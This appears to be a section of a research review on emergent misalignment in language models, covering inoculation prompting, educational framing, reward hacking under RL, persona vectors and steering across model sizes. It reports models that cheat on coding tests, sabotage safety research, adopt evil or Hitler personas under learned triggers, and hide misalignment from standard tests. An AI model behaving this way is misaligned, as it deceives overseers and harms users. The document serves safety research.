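On the inference account, training on insecure code makes a model hostile because the code suggests a bad author. The sharpest behavioral tests of this idea keep the assistant's training answers the same and change only the prompts, so that the answers no longer suggest a bad author. If a model learns a surface pattern from the code, such as loose file permissions, identical code should have the same broad effects whatever the user asked for. If it learns an intent, the effects should depend on the request. According to the abstraction hypothesis, they should depend on it more in larger models, because those are the ones that encode the intent.

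### The same code for a security class

In the original work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the user's messages to ask for vulnerable code explicitly, for example for educational purposes. Models trained on this version did not become misaligned in the same way. The researchers concluded that the assistant's perceived intent matters as well as what it writes.

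Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the experiment with seven training runs on GPT-4.1. The misalignment rate on the original eight questions was near zero, compared with about 50% for GPT-4.1 trained on the same code with ordinary requests.

In the educational control, the explicit request gives an innocent reason for the insecure code, but it also makes that code a more probable answer before training starts, so training has less to change. The accumulation account predicts fewer side effects from smaller changes, without assuming that the model infers anyone's intent. The control is therefore strong evidence against the idea that only the code matters, but weaker evidence for inference over accumulation.

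### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting turns this control into a general method. In the training prompts, researchers instruct the model to produce the unwanted behavior, then leave that instruction out when they test the model. Two papers with the same main title introduced the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on reward hacking and on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets caused some emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example nearly eliminated the misalignment, but the models still showed the narrow behaviors they had learned, even when tested without the added sentence.

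The effect depended on what the prompt meant. For insecure code, a prompt also worked if it described an assistant that often makes subtle coding errors but is otherwise helpful and honest. A similarly worded prompt that only mentioned users asking for code did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. Yet "You are evil" was much less effective than "You are malicious," which is odd if the model is only inferring whether the assistant has bad intentions.

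In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it further on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." Afterward, the model still answered in Spanish when told "You are Bob." When the second stage used a generic assistant prompt instead, the model answered the Bob prompt in German. So an inoculation prompt can work through an association the model has learned, even in a model with only 7 billion parameters. In a similar experiment with capital letters in place of German, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.

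The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), mostly measures whether a model repeats the unwanted behavior it was trained on, rather than whether it becomes misaligned on other topics. The researchers tested four behaviors: cheating on coding tests, relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers and writing toxic replies. Most of the models had 2 to 8 billion parameters. Relevant instructions generally reduced the behavior, while unrelated ones were much less effective.

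Prompts that elicited more of the behavior before training usually protected better against learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain why. The amount by which an instruction s accounts for an answer y to a request x is

A = log π₀(y | x, with s) − log π₀(y | x, without s)

where π₀ is the model's probability before fine-tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would write a certain insecure answer 0.1% of the time by default and 20% of the time if told to. Then A is ln 200, or about 5.3. Training the model to give the answer 80% of the time requires an increase of about 6.7 in log probability without the instruction, but only 1.4 with it.

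This calculation does not involve intent. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Inoculation prompting*, a commenter who had worked on the project wrote that the original theory was about making the instructions agree with the trained behavior. The commenter had since come to think that the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a reward-hacking persona. This would explain why calling the assistant malicious helps, even though it does not make insecure code look innocent. The inference account can also explain this if the model attributes the malice to the instruction rather than to its usual character.

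A smaller push from training may not be the whole explanation. None of the prompts Wichers and colleagues tried made the base version of Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, but some still protected it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that prompts meant to prevent emergent misalignment often fail to elicit it from the original model, possibly because the model refuses. Still, a prompt can make an answer much more likely without making it common enough to appear in a sample.

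### Reward hacking

The most realistic test uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models at Anthropic on coding tasks where the models could cheat the scoring. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Dubiński and colleagues report that a training prompt presenting the cheating as acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75 to 90% in tests without that prompt. Anthropic has since begun using this method to train Claude.

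In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by hard-coding the expected outputs or by ending the program before the tests ran. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a compliance violation. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. Those trained with one scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

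Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models tested. The reason is unclear, and no one has varied model size while keeping the tasks and training the same.

### The first step of training

If the framing changes what the model learns, the effect might be visible from the first update. Nadaf looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-14B by comparing the ordinary and educational datasets, which contain byte-for-byte identical code.

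For each of a set of unrelated questions, he took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. The margin M is the log probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. He then calculated

R = ∇M · u

where ∇M gives the change in the margin per unit change in each weight, and u is the direction of the first training step. A positive R means that the step favors the misaligned answer.

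R was higher for the ordinary framing in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, which would be very unlikely by chance. But the effect size, Cliff's δ, was only 0.075, which means that a random value of R from the ordinary framing would be higher than one from the other framing about 54% of the time. The effect size is small because R varies far more between questions than between framings. The framing changed R by about 7% of the push that both datasets shared.

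Most of that shared push seems to have little to do with malice, since ordinary harmless chat produced a stronger push than insecure code did. A control that kept the insecure code but broke its connection to the prompts produced an even stronger push, with a cosine of 0.032, compared with 0.019 for the intact dataset. If the push came mainly from malice implied by how the assistant treats the user, breaking that connection should have weakened it.

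The small difference at the first step also did not produce the expected difference in behavior. After training, Nadaf sampled 400 answers to the original eight questions from each model. Models trained with ordinary requests gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained with educational requests did worse, if anything, at 4.5 to 8.0%. Insecure code causes so little misalignment in this model that a small benefit from the educational framing would be hard to detect, but a difference of 20 percentage points would have been obvious.

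R predicted which questions would show the largest shifts in the model's answers during training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. However, both datasets shifted the model toward misaligned answers on average, so R mainly identified questions where the model's answers were easy to shift, whatever the framing.

### The framing gap by model size

The framing gap is the misalignment rate after training with ordinary prompts minus the rate after training with prompts that ask for or excuse the behavior. The abstraction hypothesis predicts a wider gap in larger models. The smallest models with usable figures are the three versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*.

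| Model | Change to the prompts | Rate with ordinary prompts | Rate with changed prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 6.9-billion-parameter models | Inoculation | 6.6–7.3% | 0.2–0.3% | 6–7 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Educational request | 1.8–5.2% | 4.5–8.0% | None, or reversed |
| GPT-4o | Educational request | 20% | Near zero | About 20 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Educational request | About 50% | Near zero | About 50 points |

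The gap is much wider in the OpenAI models, but this supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because the sizes of those models are unknown and the studies used different judges and training procedures.

When the changed prompts bring the rate close to zero, the gap nearly equals the rate with ordinary prompts. A gap that widens with model size then only repeats the original finding that insecure code affects some models more than others, and doesn't show that larger models are more sensitive to the framing.

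The share of misalignment that the framing removes is a better measure, because it does not automatically grow with the original rate. The inoculation prompt removed 95 to 97% of misalignment in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, almost as much as the educational request removed in GPT-4.1. The exception is the Qwen model, where the educational request removed none. Tan and colleagues found that inoculation greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, although both had less of it to begin with. These results show no clear trend with model size.

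*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a related method, which inoculates the model at an earlier stage of training, on three sizes of Nemotron 3 model. The method was not consistently effective at 30 billion parameters but worked at 120 billion. At 550 billion, it reduced misalignment outside the trained tasks but not noticeably within them. The researchers had tuned the method for the 120-billion-parameter model, so the comparison is not neutral, but they concluded that size was not the most important factor.

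Schreiber and Goldstein used 13 models covering a much wider range of sizes, but they compared insecure code with secure code, which changes both the behavior and the intent it implies. Training the same models on the educational dataset would be a much better test of whether framing matters more as models grow.

### A prompt as a condition

The main objection to all these experiments is that the changed prompt may confine the bad behavior to certain contexts instead of changing the intent it implies. A model trained to write insecure code for a class could learn to be hostile only when a conversation resembles that training. It would then pass the usual tests because they don't resemble the training.

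Dubiński and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-4.1. They gave models trained on the educational dataset the usual eight questions inside a request for class materials, with a note that the answer should contain no intentional errors. The misalignment rate rose from near zero to 7.1%. With the same wording, the rate for models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

GPT-4o models trained on the educational dataset gave misaligned answers to the reworded questions only 0.3% of the time. This fits poorly with the prediction about size and ability. If a more capable model understood the innocent explanation better, GPT-4.1 should have had less hidden misalignment than GPT-4o, but it had more. GPT-4.1 is also more susceptible to insecure code in general, but its rate with ordinary requests is only about two and a half times GPT-4o's.

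A model trained with an inoculation prompt can still give misaligned answers when some other prompts are used at test time. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers when the test prompt described it as a direct, honest assistant. The original model did not do this when given the same description.

The clearest example uses the biographical facts about Hitler from the earlier experiments on personas, this time paired with a distinctive answer format. The models behaved normally in tests without the format. In tests with it, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In most runs, the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the prompt,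 but they did so nearly 100% of the time with it. Some also did so after "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters." A model that responded to the meaning of the prompt should not treat its opposite as a cue, so shared words must be part of the explanation. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, far fewer prompts triggered the behavior.

Once triggered, the misbehavior covers many topics, as in ordinary emergent misalignment. The models had therefore learned something broad, and the prompt affected when it appeared. This weakens the claim that a new framing stops models from learning a bad character, but does not contradict the abstraction hypothesis's claim that models learn one.

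Confinement may not fully explain the educational result, though. The reworded questions produced 7.1% misalignment, far below the roughly 50% for GPT-4.1 trained with ordinary requests. Either the innocent reason also reduced what the model learned, or the rewording matched the training prompts too poorly to trigger everything it had learned.

### Fixed phrases and reworded prompts

If a prompt works as a condition for the trained behavior, its content need not be relevant. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this with prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In their insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Using different standard system prompts in training and testing also reduced it.

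They then replaced a working inoculation prompt with many rewordings that kept its meaning. If the meaning protects the model, the rewordings should work as well as the original. Instead, the rewordings removed the benefit entirely with insecure code and left only a slight benefit with bad medical advice. The protection in these experiments apparently depended on a fixed phrase that the model could learn as a cue.

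The results for GPT-4.1 are different. The educational dataset already contains requests worded in many ways, yet training on it still brings misalignment on the standard questions close to zero. Tan and colleagues' irrelevant prompts also failed to protect GPT-4.1. Riché and Warncke used weaker models, so the difference could mean that more capable models respond more to meaning and less to wording, as the abstraction hypothesis predicts. This is only a possibility, because relevant prompts also worked better than irrelevant ones in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and Riché and Warncke plotted single training runs.

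Which prompts trigger misalignment also depends on how well the training prompt explains the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the answers, the misalignment rate was 21.6% in tests that repeated the prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself under that prompt, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, although empty reasoning tags produced most of that reduction too.

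Developers can also make the triggers narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares standard inoculation with a variant called stratified inoculation prompting. On test prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, the variant produced less of the trait in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

### Tests that could separate meaning from confinement

If inoculation works by changing what the behavior implies, then teaching the model the new implication before training should also protect it, even if the training prompts stay the same. This protection could not come from the model learning to limit the behavior to a special prompt, because there would be no such prompt.

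Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers and compatible with good behavior. The model then defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating more than before. But after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. Inoculation prompts could still protect it, though one worked unreliably.

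This result favors the view that the prompt acts as a condition, but the documents may have failed to change the association that matters. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, a link the original model did not seem to have. After learning to cheat, the model trained on them gave more consequentialist answers. Documents can therefore change what cheating leads to, but perhaps not when they must overcome a strong association from pre-training. The experiment used only one model size, so it cannot show whether larger models would revise the association more easily.

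A cleaner test would train two models on the same insecure code, one with innocent reasons for it and the other with malicious reasons, without repeating any phrase often enough to become a cue. Researchers would choose prompts that make the code equally probable before training, so that both models have the same amount to learn. They would then test each model with and without cues from its training. If the models learn the implied intent, the one given innocent reasons should be less misaligned in both tests. If the prompts only confine the misalignment to contexts that resemble training, both models should appear safe without the cues and be similarly misaligned with them. Repeating the experiment on different sizes of model from one family would show whether the effect of intent grows with size, separately from the effect of the insecure code itself.

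## Internal directions that carry a trait across topics

The experiments with changed prompts show that training on the same code can have different broad effects, but they don't show what changes inside the model. If a single trait causes the broad change, adding that trait to the model before fine-tuning should produce the whole range of misbehavior, and removing it from a misaligned model should suppress all of that misbehavior.

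### Computing, adding and removing a direction

Most researchers compute a trait direction by subtracting one average from another:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations over two sets of answers, one showing a trait and the other showing its opposite. The vector reflects everything that distinguishes the two sets, so they should differ in little besides the trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which the model answers questions under an instruction to show a trait such as evil, and again under an instruction to do the opposite. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction. A judge model discarded answers that were incoherent or didn't show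 the intended trait, and the vector was computed from the rest.

Let v̂ be the same vector scaled to length 1, and let h be the model's activation at some layer. Researchers can then change h in two ways:

steering: h → h + k·v̂

projecting out: h → h − (h · v̂)v̂

Steering adds the same amount of the trait to every activation, while projecting out removes however much is already there. For example, if an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the direction is v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation's component along the direction is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Steering with k = 1 gives (3.6, 1.8) and raises the component to 3.6. Projecting out gives (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along the direction.

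Either operation can disturb a model even if the direction has no meaning, so a good experiment repeats it with random directions. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mapped misalignment directions from one model family to another. The mapped directions reduced an unwanted behavior called code spillover by 13 to 46 percentage points, but random directions did about as well. A direction may also work only in contexts like the one it came from. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 trait vectors, which had much less effect on summaries and emails than on the kind of prompt that produced them.

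### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI's feature for morally questionable characters came from a search through about 2.1 million features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen. Then they steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

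OpenAI calls the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI, subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal information. The change in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, whether the training data was code or advice. The activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the model gave no misaligned answers on the test.

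This is good evidence that a shared internal component contributes to misbehavior on many topics. But the other nine features make it hard to call that component a single trait. Several represent kinds of sarcasm or satire, and their effects differ. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce errors. Models fine-tuned on code were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No model's mix of misbehavior matched the effects of any single feature.

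Further training experiments also suggest that the broad change is partly separate from the narrow habit. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all the misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. In the toy model from the start of the report, the health advice would have lowered the shared trait t but left more of the coding habit b than the secure code did.

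### Persona vectors early in training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors at 17 points during the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They could extract a working vector for evil after about 0.22% of training. Vectors from early in pre-training still steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Humor had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. They suggest that evil appears early because it is common online and simple to portray. They found a similar pattern in Apertus-8B, another open model.

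A 7-billion-parameter model therefore has a usable direction for evil even though it is far from a capable assistant. Small models are thus unlikely to lack such a trait altogether. If narrow fine-tuning changes them less, they might represent the trait less precisely, or the training data might be more weakly connected to it.

Fine-tuning also doesn't necessarily use a direction just because that direction can cause misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, built an evil vector in Qwen2.5-32B with the recipe from *Persona Vectors*. Adding it to the original chat model raised the misalignment rate on the usual eight questions to 11.5% of all answers, but projecting it out of a version trained on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment. Projecting out a direction computed from the fine-tuned model's own answers cut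 the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, and a random direction had no such effect. However, this was a weak test of the evil vector, because the vector's effect peaked in the last layer, where the model has almost no computation left to alter.

### A subspace extracted before fine-tuning

Directions taken from a misaligned model may describe the result of fine-tuning without having caused it. Nadaf's experiments with Qwen2.5-14B avoid this problem by extracting persona subspaces from the original model. He contrasted a reckless speaker with a cautious one, separately for code, medicine, finance and sports, and kept the four main directions in each domain.

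To compare two of these subspaces, put the four perpendicular unit directions of one in the columns of a matrix U, and those of the other in V. Their overlap is

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / 4

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space overlap by 4/5,120 on average, or about 0.00078. The persona subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, and all six pairs were between 0.479 and 0.545, so the subspace for code was about as close to the others as they were to each other.

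This result is less special than the comparison with random subspaces suggests. Nadaf found an even higher overlap, 0.801, for subspaces that contrast writing styles, since a formal tone looks much the same in code and in medicine. The shared persona subspace was still mostly separate from the shared style subspace, with an overlap of only 0.182, though it had some stylistic content.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting the persona subspace out of its activations at every step. On 83 questions, the misalignment rate was 27.7% without the projection and 0.0% with it. Projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. He also added the persona subspace to the original model without fine-tuning it. As he increased the strength, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers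 stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment.

### Losing the narrow behavior too

The score may have fallen to 0.0% simply because the projection stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the first place. On the trained topic, the share of answers that followed the training data fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf points out that he used the same alignment score to measure narrow and broad behavior, so anything that raises alignment everywhere will appear to erase the narrow lesson. He also can't tell whether the projection removed a misaligned trait or the ability to portray any bad character. The experiment shows that this subspace is involved in learning to be a reckless adviser, but not that blocking it would let a model learn the narrow behavior without the broad one.

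The random control is also weaker than it looks. The random subspace has as many dimensions as the persona subspace, but the model's activations may vary much less within it, and removing directions the model barely uses would do little damage. Another concern is that the persona subspace overlaps a direction for the model's normal assistant character, with an average cosine of 0.565, but the result was still 0.0% when Nadaf removed the overlap first.

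Projecting the subspace out only after fine-tuning removed about 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. Either much of the trained behavior works through other components, or the projection is less effective at that stage. Nadaf also projected the subspace out of the weight gradient, so that training could not make changes along it. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without this restriction. The trait appears in the activations along these directions, but the weight changes that produce it apparently lie outside the subspace.

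Pushing a model away from the trait during training can make the trait stronger afterward. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice while steering it away from a misalignment direction, then tested it without the steering. The misalignment rate rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion one, while steering with random directions caused no increase. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering, which drives the activations below their normal level along the direction. Projecting out the direction sets that component to zero, which leaves training nothing to compensate for. The opposite results of steering and projection therefore don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to infer from one intervention how much a trait matters.

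### How the loss curves along the trait

A trait might change easily because the loss barely responds to it. Nadaf calls this the strongest form of the inference account. In that case, the model could shift its estimate of the author a long way at almost no cost elsewhere. He tested this by moving the weights a distance δ along a chosen direction and fitting the rise in a behavioral loss to

rise in loss ∝ |δ|ᵖ

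Near an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with distance raised to the power p = 2, so a move of 0.1 raises the loss a hundredth as much as a move of 1. If the loss were unusually flat, p might be 4, and the same small move would raise it only a ten-thousandth as much. Nadaf measured a p of 2.001 along the persona directions and 2.002 along random ones, so the loss was not unusually flat along either. It curved about seven times as strongly along the persona directions as along the random ones.

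However, these are directions in weight space, which Nadaf derived from the updates of already misaligned models. He has not measured how they relate to the subspace in the activations. He also did not repeat the measurement with directions from harmless fine-tuning, so the stronger curvature may be typical of any direction that fine-tuning uses. The result is evidence against one explanation of why the trait changes easily, but not against the existence of the trait.

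### Bad data in four domains

The detailed results on spreading bad data over several domains support the inference account less than the main finding suggests. Nadaf kept the total at 230,447 tokens and measured how much training raised the log probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The four-domain mixture raised it by 128.2 nats. Adding the weight changes from four separately trained adapters raised it by 115.6, and an equally varied mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2. Most of the rise therefore did not depend on the data being bad. The bad mixture exceeded the harmless one by about 13 nats, roughly a tenth of the total rise.

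The result also depends on the measure. When Nadaf subtracted the rise in the log probability of aligned answers, the mixture scored 9.2 nats below the combined adapters but still 6.3 above the harmless mixture. In sampled answers, the misalignment rate was 26.9% for the four-domain mixture and averaged 15.4% for single domains, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Data from only code and finance gave a rate of 41.0%. The harmless mixture gave only 1.0%, so variety alone does not explain the misalignment, but it is uncertain whether spreading bad data over more domains strengthens the effect.

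### Villains in open models and on the web

Vetter and colleagues repeated OpenAI's search in four open models with publicly available sparse autoencoders. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security data, then read descriptions of the features that had become more active and chose 25 to 39 of them. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when used to steer the aligned models. All rates below are for the original eight questions.

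| Model | Parameters (billions) | Strongest feature | Highest rate from steering | Average rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 29% |

Random features from the same pool almost never had this effect. Their best rates averaged 0.2% or less in the three models tested this way, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen features. This supports a causal role for features that represent characters and their attitudes, but not for one trait in particular. In Gemma 2, different features made the model megalomaniacal, prescriptive about gender or inclined to rally crowds.

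A feature that causes misalignment in an aligned model isn't necessarily the cause of misalignment in a fine-tuned model. Subtracting the strongest Qwen and Gemma 2 features did not reliably restore alignment across the three training topics. Strengthening a feature that fine-tuning had weakened sometimes worked better. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for the assistant's role in the Llama model trained on bad medical data, the model's misalignment rate fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken the helpful character as well as strengthen a harmful one.

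To see what kind of text these features respond to, the researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic writing on many subjects. The researchers used these documents in their experiment with human-written text. Training on lightly edited versions gave a misalignment rate of at most 4.6%, and 32% of the answers in the run with that rate were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote with the same documents as inspiration gave a rate of up to 10.8%, with only 5% of the answers incoherent.

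Both format and content contributed to this difference. Generated questions and answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misalignment in Gemma 3, compared with 10.4% for those inspired by the villainous documents under the same training. But training on the raw documents increased the activity of the targeted feature in 21 of 23 cases without producing coherent misalignment, so a more active villain feature evidently isn't enough to cause it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the generated examples may attach an existing character to the assistant's role.

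### When directions agree, and when they don't

If different kinds of bad data strengthen the same trait, the resulting models should share a misalignment direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported such a match in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo's team computed a direction from a rank-1 fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B, used it to steer the original model, and projected it out of that fine-tune and two others. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Nadaf found similar agreement between the activation changes in three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice (0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters).

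Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found shared components in a model with only 3 billion parameters. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the same three kinds of advice and examined the attention heads, which move information between tokens. They ranked 368 heads by how far each one pushed the original model toward the misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model's reduced misalignment on nine questions:

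| Training data | Before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

However, the three advice datasets come from the same researchers and share a conversational format. Li and colleagues therefore compared the directions from advice and code in two 32-billion-parameter models, averaging the cosine similarity over layers.

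| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

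Another experiment tested whether projecting out one model's direction could repair a different model. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Projecting out its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but projecting out the direction from the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Without a random direction for comparison, it is unclear whether the increase is related to the two traits or is a side effect of disturbing the model.

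The table gives reason to doubt the high cosines as well as the low ones. The directions for dangerous medical advice and a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos have a cosine of 0.80, even though the two share little malice. When the same medical advice is written as code, the cosine falls to 0.46. These directions seem to reflect the format of the training data as well as any trait, so a shared format could explain some of the apparent convergence, and a difference in format could hide a trait that the models share.

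Drake and Eberstadt addressed part of this problem by whitening the activations, which rescales them so that directions along which all activations vary strongly don't dominate the comparison. In Qwen2.5-32B, whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The code and medical directions had the highest cosine after whitening, at 0.27, and the other pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. This suggests that the directions share some component, but most of each direction is specific to its dataset. As in the Olmo model, projecting out the code direction didn't reduce misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, though here it didn't increase misalignment either.

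In GPT-4o, by contrast, subtracting a single feature reduced misalignment from both code and advice. A larger model may connect the two more closely, as the abstraction hypothesis predicts. A sparse autoencoder may also separate the trait from the format better than a simple difference of averages does. None of these studies tested these explanations by using the same method on small and large models.

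### Characters that become harder to tell apart

Most of these experiments treat fine-tuning as strengthening one trait or weakening another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. When GPT-4o answered a questionnaire about morality in the role of 100 different characters, 19% of its answers were at the top or bottom of the scale. That figure rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Across four models, the consistency of repeated answers fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so fine-tuning on code of any kind caused much of the instability.

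For a view inside a model, the researchers gave 1,000 character descriptions to Qwen3-235B and calculated the participation ratio of its activations:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance between characters along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the characters vary equally along ten directions, PR is 10, and if nearly all the variation is along one, PR is close to 1. Making every character more malicious by the same amount would leave PR unchanged. At the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about seven percentage points larger than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only half a point.

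This suggests that fine-tuning did more than shift all the characters in one direction, though the effect is small and comes from one training run per dataset. The result is also compatible with a stronger malicious trait, since a model could become both more hostile and worse at telling characters apart.

### Model sizes tested

| Study | Models | Parameters (billions) | What the researchers tested inside the model |
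|---|---|---|---|
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5 | 3 | Attention heads shared by three advice-trained models |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo 3, Apertus | 7, 8 | Persona vectors during pre-training |
| Vetter and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | 7, 8, 9, 27 | Steering with persona features |
| Soligo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 14 | A direction shared by separate fine-tunes |
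| Nadaf | Qwen2.5 | 14 | Removing and adding a persona subspace |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5 | 7, 32 | Steering during training at both sizes, overlap and transfer at 32 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Olmo 3.1 | 32 | Agreement between code and advice directions |
| *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* | Qwen3 | 235 | How many directions distinguish characters |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Unpublished | Persona features |

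None of these studies shows that a trait accounts for more of the broad change in larger models. The steering results from Vetter and colleagues seem to come closest, because the highest rate of misalignment rises with each increase in size, from 16% to 62%. But the rate more than doubles between the models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, which are close in size and come from different developers. The sparse autoencoder for the largest model also has twice as many features as the others, so it may isolate a villainous character more cleanly. Each rate comes from the best feature in a hand-picked set. And Gemma 2 was easier to steer toward misalignment than Llama, but less misaligned on average after fine-tuning.

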